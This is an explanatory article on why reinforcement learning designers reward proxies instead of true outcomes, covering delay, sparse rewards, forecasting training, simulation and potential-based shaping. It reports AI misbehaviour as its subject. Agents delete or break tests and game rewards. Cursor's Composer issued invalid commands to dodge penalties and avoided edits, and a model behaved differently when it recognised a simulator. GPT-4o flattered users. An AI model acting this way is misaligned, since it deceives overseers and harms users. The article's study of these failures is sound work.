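# Why designers reward proxies: delayed, sparse and costly observation of true outcomes

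## What designers want and what they can reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers have used it to build chess programs and walking robots, and developers of language models use it to make their models better at writing code and answering questions. Outside games, a good score is hard to get. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, pointed out that an Atari game comes with a score, while answering email or running a business does not. When designers cannot score the result they care about, because it lies years ahead or costs too much to check, they score something else that they hope goes along with it. Researchers call this a proxy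 reward.

### Agents, returns and horizons

The agent is the system that learns. At each step it receives some information about its situation and takes an action. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability. An episode is one complete run, from a starting situation to an end such as checkmate or a finished piece of work. The reward is the number the agent receives after each step, and in many tasks it is zero until the last step.

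The return is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. If r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next and so on, then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

where n is the number of steps left and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. A survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of an agent that earns a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With γ at 0.99, arriving in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving in 17 steps is worth 0.84, so discounting favours speed. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

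Training raises the probability of actions that did better than usual. In one of the simplest algorithms, the agent keeps a preference score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it has two ways to fix a bug and picks each half the time. It tries the first and gets a reward of 1, against an average so far of 0.5. The algorithm raises the first score and lowers the second in proportion to the difference. With a step size of 0.4, the probability of the first fix rises to 55%. A reward of 0 would have cut it to 45%. In tasks with many steps, the return replaces the single reward, so an early action gains probability when rewards follow later. Because the algorithm uses no other information about the outcome, a fix that earned its reward by luck or by a trick gains as much probability as a sound one.

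The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards influence the training of the present action. A discount factor, γ, sets this horizon without a sharp cutoff, because the weight of a reward shrinks with distance but never reaches zero. The horizon is usually measured as 1/(1 − γ), which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the "effective horizon". This is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value. The horizon's length in time depends on how often the agent acts, so 20 steps last two seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second.

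### True outcome, recorded outcome and proxy reward

Suppose an agent maintains a software library, a package of code that other programs depend on. It receives a request such as a bug report, edits the code and submits a change. The designer wants the library to be easy to maintain over the next two years, but today they can check only whether the tests pass. These tests are small programs that run the code and compare its results with the correct ones.

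The true outcome is the result the designer cares about, whether or not anyone ever measures it. For the library, it is the hours engineers will spend on upkeep over two years. The recorded outcome is what the training system measures at the end of an episode and treats as the result, in this case whether the submitted change passes the tests. A proxy reward is computed from something other than the true outcome and is meant to stand in for it. The simplest one for the library gives 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The designer might also add 0.1 during the episode for each failing test the agent fixes, or add a reviewer's score for readability. Either addition would change the proxy reward but not the recorded outcome. In chess, the designer wants wins and the program records them directly, so a reward for winning is not a proxy.

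Test results can mislead in both directions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it concluded that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the figure is better evidence about the tests than about the limits of the agents. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that a test written to check one particular change can also fail a different and equally good solution.

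Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether code that passes today is easier to work on later. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents sequences of three real maintenance tasks. They ran each later task twice, once on code left by human developers and once on code the agent had modified in earlier tasks. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, mainly because that code was often already broken. Two thirds of the versions they inherited from themselves failed hidden tests from earlier tasks. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task still needed doing, the disadvantage disappeared (+2.7 points, 95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

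Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that AI-written code can be harder to build on than human code even when it passes its tests. They removed functions from existing projects, had four AI models rewrite them from scratch, and kept only the rewrites that restored all the tested behaviour. Each model then attempted a further task, once on its own rewrite and once on the human original. In 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, the model succeeded less often on its rewrite, by as much as 13.1 points. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it better.

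The two studies may disagree partly because their jobs differed in size. In the first study, the developers' own solutions changed a median of 17 lines, while the 13.1-point drop came from a benchmark of longer edits across several files. For the library agent's designer, a test suite that retains every earlier test looks like a much better recorded outcome than one covering only the current job, though it may still miss some of the extra work the code causes later. Neither study observed the true outcome, because both stopped after one or two further tasks, done by agents, and counted successes instead of engineers' hours. The benchmark *SWE-CI* (2026) likewise equates maintainability with correctness on future modifications. That is still a substitute for what the designer wants, though it is measured later than today's tests and is closer to the true outcome.

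Designers also use proxies when they could reward the true outcome directly. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a small simulated world in which an agent needs food and water. The agent's score was the number of steps it spent not hungry. This score was exact and readily available, and every algorithm the participants could choose was able to learn from it. Yet 97% of them added their own rewards and penalties, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy did not achieve the highest possible score. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for each step the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so an agent maximizing that reward would stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Most participants had ranked the possible situations from worst to best and thought too little about how the rewards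 would add up.

### Four obstacles

Designers have different reasons for not rewarding the true outcome, and these are easy to confuse. Leike and colleagues list both highly technical subjects and delayed effects, such as those of a new gene in an ecosystem, among the things that make results hard for people to evaluate. They also describe how much work it takes to read a whole novel in order to grade its author. More readers would solve that problem, whereas more ecologists might predict the gene's effects better but would still have to wait to observe them.

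A delayed outcome can be observed only long after the action, measured in calendar time. A sparse reward is zero in nearly all steps or episodes because the agent seldom succeeds. A rare outcome is an event, usually a bad one, that happens so seldom that the data contain few or no cases. Evaluation cost is the money, labour or equipment needed to judge one result properly.

Textbooks use "delayed reward" in another sense, for a reward that comes many steps after the action that earned it. The number of steps can be unrelated to the time that passes. A game between fast chess programs may run to a hundred moves and last a second. The library agent may submit its change after forty steps and ten minutes, two years before the true outcome. Setting the discount factor γ to 1 would not help, because the episode ends long before that outcome and includes no reward for it.

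Sparse rewards and rare accidents both leave the designer with few informative cases, but the first problem eases as the agent improves, while the second gets worse. A novice that never beats a strong opponent gets a reward of zero every time, and gets fewer zeros as it improves. A better agent also has fewer accidents, which makes the remaining risk harder to measure.

| Outcome | Delayed? | Sparse? | Rare? | Costly to judge? |
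|---|---|---|---|---|
| A win at chess | No, known at the last move | Yes, nothing before the end and few wins for a weak player | No | No, the rules settle it |
| A user still active after six months | Yes, by six months | No | No | No, one database query |
| A death on the road | No, known promptly | No, most trips succeed | Yes | No, public records suffice |
| An expert's verdict on a legal memo | Hardly, a few hours or days | No, every memo can get one | No | Yes, a lawyer's time |
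| A cancer prevented by advice | Yes, often by decades | No, most recipients stay healthy anyway | Yes, few would have developed it | Yes, long follow-up of large groups |

The answers depend on which outcome the designer has in mind. If they want the memo's advice to hold up in court, the expert's verdict is itself a proxy, and the true outcome is delayed and rare, since few memos come before a judge. The last column covers only the expense of observing the outcome, which is small for a road death. Designers still can't gather more cases by letting the agent cause deaths, because of the harm. The library's maintenance cost is delayed and somewhat costly to judge, because someone must log the hours and work out which ones the agent's change caused. It is neither sparse nor rare, since every library needs some upkeep.

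Delay slows learning, sparse and rare results provide few examples to learn from, and the expense of judgments limits how many a budget can cover.

### Outcomes nobody observes and goals nobody can define

Nobody can observe whether a particular person would have developed cancer without advice on preventing it. A trial can estimate how many cancers the advice prevented on average by comparing people who received it with people who did not. Training can often use such estimates, because an average difference between two kinds of advice is enough to favour the better one. But some decisions have no comparison group. If a government signs a treaty on an adviser's recommendation, the designer can never observe what would have happened if the government had refused, no matter how long they wait or how much they spend. Any reward for how much the advice improved matters has to rest on an assumption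 about that outcome.

Other goals have no agreed outcome to observe. Booth and colleagues could check their participants' work because they had chosen a task with an exact score, and they concede that specifying such a score is often hard. A designer who wants a good novel cannot write down a formula for one. Readers can often recognize quality they cannot define, though, and their verdict can serve as the recorded outcome, although reading takes time. But if careful readers with unlimited time still disagree about which of two novels is better, and share no standard for settling the question, there is no true outcome against which to measure a proxy's error.

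### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, so the choice of proxy determines which hacks are available to the agent and how much reward each one earns.

The library agent could delete a failing test. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a testbed where such hacks are easy to count. The agent receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the solution in another, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking program returns "True", and the true reward is 1 if the solution is correct, so a run that scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the truth is a hack. Leike and colleagues call interference with the process that computes the reward "reward tampering", and exploiting a mistake in the reward itself, as the agent that drinks indefinitely does,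 "reward gaming". A hack may also take one step or several, a distinction that matters for *MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents with less foresight.

The reference to the designer's understanding keeps good work from being faulted for being surprising. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, once made a move that no human would have recommended, and the move turned the game in its favour. No designer who understood the move would object to it, however surprising it was.

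According to *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy as "unhackable" relative to the true reward if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The library's tests fail this condition because an agent can raise its pass rate by deleting tests while maintenance costs climb. The condition is demanding because it covers every change of policy that raises the proxy return, including changes a given agent would never find. A proxy can therefore fail it and still serve well for an agent too weak to discover the bad policies.

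## Delay: what it costs to wait for the outcome

### Learning rounds and samples

Suppose the designer of the library agent bases the reward on upkeep itself, measured over one year instead of two. The agent edits real libraries, engineers log their hours for a year, and the training procedure updates the policy on the results. One pass through this cycle is a learning round, and a three-year project has time for 3 of them. If the designer instead rewards a proxy available after a week, such as the number of bug reports by then, the same project has time for about 156 rounds.

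Running more episodes in parallel does not add rounds of feedback. If the agent worked on a million libraries at once, then after a year the designer would know the policy's success rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But every episode would have tested the policy as it stood at the start of the year. If the results suggested a better way of organising code, the agent could not try it until the second year, and nobody would know how it turned out until that year ended.

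Suppose each round of training halves the remaining error, the gap between the agent's performance and the best it could achieve. After three yearly rounds on the true outcome, 12.5% of the error is left. Training on the weekly proxy is much faster, but the error stops falling at a floor because the policy that scores best on the proxy falls somewhat short on the true outcome. If this bias amounts to 5% of the original error, the weekly learner has about 11% left after four weeks and close to 5% after ten, and the remaining 146 rounds reduce it very little. The designer who waits needs five years to do better. If the bias is 20%, the designer who waits is already ahead at the end of the third year. Real learning rates are less regular than this, and assuming a fixed floor favors the proxy, because further rounds can push the true error back up if the proxy allows reward hacking.

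Samples can replace rounds when the designer can list the alternatives in advance. Finding a number between 1 and a million by asking whether it is larger than some value takes 20 questions if they are asked one at a time. Asking 100 at a time takes only three rounds, but 300 questions in total. Similarly, the designer could test 100 coding styles side by side in the first year. This works less well when good options can be found only by learning from earlier results. For example, an agent has to write working code before it can find out which working code ages well.

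Staggering the work does not remove the delay either. If the agent starts a new batch of libraries every week, results arrive weekly from the second year on, and the designer can update the policy each time. But each update is based on decisions made a year earlier, and testing it takes another year.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system with the same structure on a scale of days. Every evening the system selects about 500 questions whose answers should be known by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. A language model searches the web and gives a probability for each. The system stores the searches and forecasts, collects the answers a day later, computes the rewards and updates the model. Three open-source models improved over successive days of training. The system gets hundreds of samples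 a day but makes only one update, and it can update daily only because it chooses questions with next-day answers. If the questions took a year to settle, it would store more than 180,000 forecasts before its first update.

### Old policies and a changed world

Delay causes another problem if the designer updates the policy before the results arrive, because those results describe a policy that is no longer in use. Most reinforcement learning for language models relies on the policy gradient, an estimate of how small changes to the policy would affect its average reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that this estimate is valid only for actions sampled from the policy being trained. They work at Cursor, which makes a code editor, and their Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. After each update, their samples come only from the previous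 version, so they release the new one to users and collect fresh samples, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

Reweighting can make old episodes partly usable by counting an episode more heavily if the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce it. Over long episodes, the weights become extreme. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 40 actions, the episode gets a weight of 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, and a handful of such episodes can dominate the estimate. Reweighting also can't recover the results of actions the old policy never took. The designer could avoid the problem by freezing the policy for the year, but then the agent would not improve for users during that year.

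Even if the policy is frozen, conditions change during the wait. Over a year, the library's users change, the language it is written in gets a new version, and engineers may start using AI tools that make some kinds of messy code easy to maintain. The logged hours then reflect last year's conditions. How much this matters depends on how fast conditions change, and the mathematical results on delayed feedback are very different for stable and unpredictable environments.

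### Delay in the theory of online learning

Online learning is the study of algorithms that learn while making a long series of decisions. An algorithm's regret is the total reward of the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, minus the reward the algorithm collected. In stochastic problems, every outcome comes independently from the same probability distribution, while in adversarial problems the outcomes can follow any sequence, including one designed to mislead the algorithm. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems and multiplies it in adversarial ones.

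Their method for stochastic problems wraps an ordinary algorithm, one designed for immediate feedback, in a system of queues. Each possible action has its own queue of results. When the ordinary algorithm asks for the result of an action, the wrapper supplies an old one from the queue if it can. If the queue is empty, the wrapper keeps taking that action in the real world until a result comes back. Since all results of an action follow the same distribution, an old result is as good as a new one, and the ordinary algorithm learns as if there were no delay. The only loss comes from actions the wrapper takes while it waits:

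regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse action i is than the best action, on average, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results for action i outstanding at once.

In an adversarial problem old results can't stand in for new ones. The wrapper therefore runs several copies of the ordinary algorithm. A copy that has made a decision does nothing until its result arrives, and other copies make the decisions in between. With a constant delay of τ decisions this takes τ + 1 copies, each of which learns from only a small share of the experience. If f(n) bounds the ordinary algorithm's regret over n decisions, the bound with delay is

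(τ + 1) · f(n / (τ + 1))

Suppose f(n) is √n, a typical rate, and the algorithm makes 10,000 decisions. Without delay, the bound is 100. A delay of 99 decisions raises the adversarial bound to 100 × √100, or 1,000. In a stochastic problem with two actions, one worse than the other by 0.1, the same delay adds at most 9.9.

Joulani and colleagues could not prove that their bounds were the best possible when the learner sees only the result of the action it took. Later work has largely settled that case. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that nearly matches the known lower limits in both stochastic and adversarial problems, without being told which kind it faces. Delay adds a term to the bound for each kind. The stochastic term depends on how many results are outstanding at once and does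 not grow with the length of the project. The adversarial term is the square root of the sum of all the delays, so it keeps growing. In the example above it is about 995, close to the 2013 figure.

The stochastic result is reassuring only for long projects. If each outcome takes a year to arrive and decisions come at a steady rate, the agent makes a third of its decisions before it sees any outcome in a three-year project, compared with a thirtieth in a thirty-year project.

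The theory also makes assumptions that rarely hold when the learner is a large neural network. The stochastic result covers a fixed list of actions, where samples can most easily replace rounds. Neither wrapper handles actions that change the situation the agent faces next, as a bad edit to a library does. Joulani and colleagues also assume that the length of a delay is unrelated to how well things went. In software the two are often related, because a broken change brings complaints within days, while a sound one is confirmed only after a long time without them. An agent trained on the results that have arrived so far would therefore see too many failures. The algorithm also can't learn from results that arrive after the project has ended.

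### Why long horizons put predictions into the reward

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that when an action's outcome arrives too late to be used in any training run, the reward for that action must include somebody's prediction of its consequences.

1. A designer may care about effects that lie very far off. Someone who wants people to be happier may want an agent to advance basic science, because this could one day improve the treatment of cancer.
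2. Training can use an effect only if it shows up while training is still going on. Christiano's example of an impossible case is a horizon of 40 years. Treating the task as a long sequence of steps, with rewards passed back from later to earlier ones, does not help if the last step lies decades away.
3. The training procedure therefore has to reward the action before its distant effects have happened.
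4. At that point the distant effects can influence the reward only through what someone expects them to be.

So the overseer who sets the reward has to predict what will happen and judge how good it would be. Christiano accepts that the agent's long-range competence is in some sense limited by the competence of this prediction. He also lets the overseer wait until the agent has carried out the action and study its short-term effects before deciding on the reward.

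The step about training time is a matter of degree. A three-year project has time for a few rounds with a one-year outcome and none with a 40-year outcome, and designers will disagree about how long a delay between those is too long. The step about expectations is firmer, and it applies to crude proxies as well as to careful judgments. A designer who rewards passing tests in order to get code that is cheap to maintain is predicting that code which passes will be. They make this prediction once and apply it to every change, however unusual, whereas an overseer using far-sighted approval makes a separate prediction for each action. Christiano presents his conclusion as the only real approach he can see, so a designer has reason to look for others. Records of past cases, simulators and training on short tasks all seem to offer ways to learn about distant outcomes without waiting for them.

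### Learning from cases already settled

Designers can often avoid the wait by training on past events whose outcomes are already known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label*, training a language model to forecast events whose outcomes it did not know. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training data. They took news articles published up to a certain date, generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next, and had a separate model find the answers in later news. The model under training saw only the earlier articles. It gave four forecasts for each question, and the reward for each was the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what actually happened. A forecast of 90% earns −0.11 if the event occurs and −2.30 if it does not, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A model earns the highest average reward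 by reporting the true probability.

After training on 5,120 questions, the model's Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, barely worse than the model's score before training. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

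An earlier study by Turtel and colleagues, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), used 100,000 past questions, nine tenths of them synthetic, and reached 0.190 on a different test set by combining seven runs of its best model. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web during training, with filters to block anything published after a question's cutoff date. Trained on just over 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket, the model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. With 265 test questions, that difference is too small to separate the two. Questions are plentiful, at least for outcomes a few weeks away. A comparison run in *AlphaBet* (2026) used 52,183 of them, all settled within about seven months, and gave the model only evidence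 more than 30 days older than the answer.

These systems escape the limit on rounds because the designer can test each new version of the model immediately on stored outcomes. This works because a forecast does not affect the event, so the record contains the right answer whatever probability the model gives for rain in Dallas. When an agent's choice changes the outcome, past cases are still a good source of predictions, but they cannot replace waiting altogether. A software library's records show how much upkeep it needed after its developers' changes, but not how much it would have needed after the agent's. The designer could fit a model to thousands of past changes and use it to estimate the upkeep a new one would require. The reward would then include a prediction, as Christiano's argument requires, but the prediction would come from data rather than an overseer's opinion.

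They also have to be free of hindsight, which is hard to ensure. A language model may have read about the outcome during training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by late 2023. A model with a later knowledge cutoff may remember the answer, and its score then understates the error it would make without that knowledge. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a set contains only questions settled by January 2024, and one of them asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be settled until 2036. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had been settled early in this way. It also found that search engines can return later information despite date limits.

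Turtel and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using only events after their model's knowledge cutoff. This keeps the forecasting horizons short, and theirs ran from days to several weeks. For a ten-year forecast, the designer could take a question from 2016 that was settled in 2026, but the training text of a model with a 2025 cutoff covers nine of those ten years. A valid test would need a model trained only on text from before 2016, which would leave much less text to learn from.

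The designer also cannot reuse the same cases indefinitely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that enough passes over a set of outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which is probably a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Stopping early helps, but it means fewer rounds of training.

### Simulating the future

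Simulation lets the agent act and still see results quickly. A chess program can play millions of games in the time a person needs for a few, and every result is correct because the program contains the complete rules. A simulated software library could go through two years of bug reports and feature requests in an afternoon. In principle, this restores both the rounds of feedback and the agent's influence on the outcome.

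A simulator's results are only as good as its model of cause and effect. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Cursor in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that simulated coding environments have worked very well for training Composer, the company's coding agent. It is easy to simulate the computer that runs the agent's commands but much harder to simulate the person who gives it instructions, and models that imitate users introduce errors of their own. Upkeep over two years depends on what many such people will want and how well they will understand each other's code. Whoever builds the simulator has to predict all of this, so the prediction Christiano describes is still needed, but for building the simulated world instead of the reward. To check those predictions, the designer needs real two-year outcomes, though fewer than training on them would take.

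An agent may also learn behavior that earns reward only in the simulator. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then behaves differently in training than it does for users, taking actions that earn more reward in the simulation. He gives no figures for how often this happens. If it is common, a high score in the simulator is weak evidence of how the agent behaves outside it, and more simulated training could widen the difference between its behavior in training and in use.

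### Training on short tasks

A designer can also leave distant outcomes out of training altogether, by training the agent on tasks that take minutes, hours or days and then giving it a task that takes a year. This relies on a prediction that the agent's skill will carry over to longer tasks, rather than on predictions about the effects of particular actions.

Training on shorter tasks might carry over to longer ones. A method that handles tasks lasting from one second to one month already covers a range of more than a million to one, and extending it to two years adds a factor of only 24. Some skills also seem to be the same at any timescale. A system that forecasts well one, ten and a hundred days ahead has presumably learned something about evidence and uncertainty that applies at a thousand days. The designer may also need only a little long-term data to adjust an agent that is nearly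 right, and historical records could plausibly supply thousands of examples of one-year plans and their outcomes.

Other tasks change in kind as they get longer. Making someone richer in the next hundred minutes means making a few trades, while doing it over a year could mean learning a profession or starting a business. Helping a person understand a subject takes an explanation if they have ten minutes, and original research if they have a year and the answer is unknown. Practice at the short version of such a task teaches little about the long one. The forecasting experiments do not show whether this is also true of forecasting, because Turtel and colleagues mixed horizons of days and weeks in training and reported one score for all of them.

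Skill is also only part of what has to carry over from short tasks to long ones. If the agent was rewarded on every short task when a person judged that it had followed instructions, it may have learned to follow instructions, or to produce results that the person would rate highly. On short tasks these lead to nearly the same behavior, because the person can see most of what the agent did. On a year-long task with many hidden steps they can lead to different behavior, and we can't tell from the agent's record on short tasks which one it learned. Optimists reply that an agent that is bad at fooling people for most of its training is more likely to have learned to follow instructions. This is a guess about how neural networks generalize, and researchers who have thought hard about it disagree.

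Long trials can still test the guess. A designer who cannot wait a year for each of 156 updates may be able to wait a year once before relying on the agent, and can examine that one trial far more closely than any training episode. The trial will reveal an agent that is plainly incompetent over a year. It is less reliable at exposing an agent that has learned to look good, because the people assessing it can be misled too.

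### Fast feedback in deployed assistants

Companies with millions of users can also train on users' immediate reactions. OpenAI added such a signal when training an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

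OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the ratings' effect from that of the other changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week the update was withdrawn, says more directly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

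The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. If flattery pleases people in the moment and harms them later, a test that measures only their immediate reactions won't detect the harm. OpenAI could have drawn more testers from ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users, but that would only have made the same measurement more precise.

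OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily but didn't explain how it would measure this. To find out whether someone is glad of the assistant's advice six months later, the company must either wait six months or predict the answer.

Cursor has pushed the fast approach further, with better results so far. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version of Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the next version. In a comparison between versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and the measures are close to the ones the company trains on.

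Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing the work. At first Cursor discarded episodes that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulator, because people with work to finish will complain. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly. A programmer sees within the hour that the agent has stopped editing, but not that an edit will take up two days of their colleagues' time next year. Users also have no reason to complain about behavior they like, as was the case for those who liked GPT-4o's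 flattery.

Cursor expects its agents to take on longer jobs and to hear from users only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be scarcer but more informative, because the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. The company could wait longer for feedback and still complete many rounds. One round every five hours comes to more than 5,000 in three years, and one a day comes to about 1,100.

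## Sparse and rare results: too few events to learn from

Fast feedback is of little use when nearly every episode ends the same way. Suppose the library agent takes on a job of 50 steps and gets each step right with probability 0.9. It receives a reward of 1 if all 50 steps are right and 0 otherwise. It succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it receives no reward in about 193 of every 194 episodes, even though it gets 90% of its steps right on average.

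### How quickly success becomes rare

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. In groups of 16 attempts at the 50-step job, this happens about 92% of the time. On average, a developer would have to run about 13 groups, or some 200 attempts, to get one group that contains a success.

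The share of wasted groups rises steeply with the length of the job, even though the agent is equally reliable at every step:

| Steps in the job | Chance of success | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 7% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.96% |

Information theory gives another measure of the waste. A result carries more information the less predictable it is, and a fair coin toss carries one bit. In the 50-step job, a success carries 7.6 bits but happens only once in 194 episodes, and each failure carries less than 0.01 bits. The average is about 0.05 bits per episode. If someone instead reported whether each step was right, and the steps were independent, an episode would carry about 23 bits, or 500 times as much.

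Even when one attempt in a group succeeds, the training signal is noisy. GRPO credits all the steps of an attempt equally, so it makes every step of the successful attempt more likely and every step of the failed attempts less likely, although about 45 of the 50 steps in each failed attempt were right. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Outcomes to Actions* that the same good action can be rewarded in one attempt and penalized in another, depending on what the agent does later. This noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

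Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent does household chores through text commands. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the actions that the agent took repeatedly in identical situations received credit in some attempts and blame in others. Between 39% and 47% of all attempts completed part of a chore without finishing it, and these received zero reward, the same as attempts that completed nothing.

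The problem shrinks quickly as the agent improves. At 95% reliability per step it finishes the 50-step job 8% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61% of the time. A developer can help a weaker agent get started by giving it the first 40 steps already done correctly. At 90% reliability per step, it then completes the other ten in 35% of attempts, and the developer can supply fewer steps as it gets better. But someone has to produce those correct steps. The standard remedy is to reward partial progress.

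### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards during an episode to guide the agent towards a result it seldom reaches. The designer of the library agent added a reward of 0.1 for each failing test the agent fixes. But the agent can break a test and fix it again, earning 0.1 each time. Eleven of these fixes earn 1.1, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the job. If the episode is long enough, the best policy under this reward is to keep breaking and fixing the same test.

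Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal and did not penalize it for moving away. The agent rode in circles, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer whose bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

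Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such faults to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough measure of how promising it is. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With the discount factor γ at 1, the bonus is simply the rise in potential, and a fall costs the agent as much as an equal rise earns. Over a three-step episode, the discounted bonuses add up to

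(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum, and it works for any number of steps. If the designer sets the potential at the end of every episode to 0, only −Φ₀ remains, which depends only on the starting situation, not on what the agent does. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the policy that was best without the bonuses is still best with them.

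For the library agent, Φ could be 0.1 times the number of originally failing tests that now pass. Fixing a test then adds 0.1 to the agent's reward and breaking it again subtracts 0.1, so repeatedly breaking and repairing a test gains nothing. When the episode ends, whatever total the agent has accumulated this way is subtracted from its reward.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, in general, the bonus must have this form. Any other bonus can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows enough about the environment to rule that out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward that leaves a task's best policies the same.

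The theorem covers which policy is best but does not guarantee that the agent will find it sooner. For an agent crossing a grid, a University of Queensland textbook suggests a potential of 1 minus the distance to the goal, with that distance scaled to the size of the grid. On a five-by-five grid with the goal in one corner, the opposite corner has potential 0 and, with γ at 1, each step towards the goal earns 1/8. The textbook warns that shaping can slow learning as well as speed it up. For example, if a wall blocks the direct route, this potential draws the agent to the wall, and it has to accept losses to get round.

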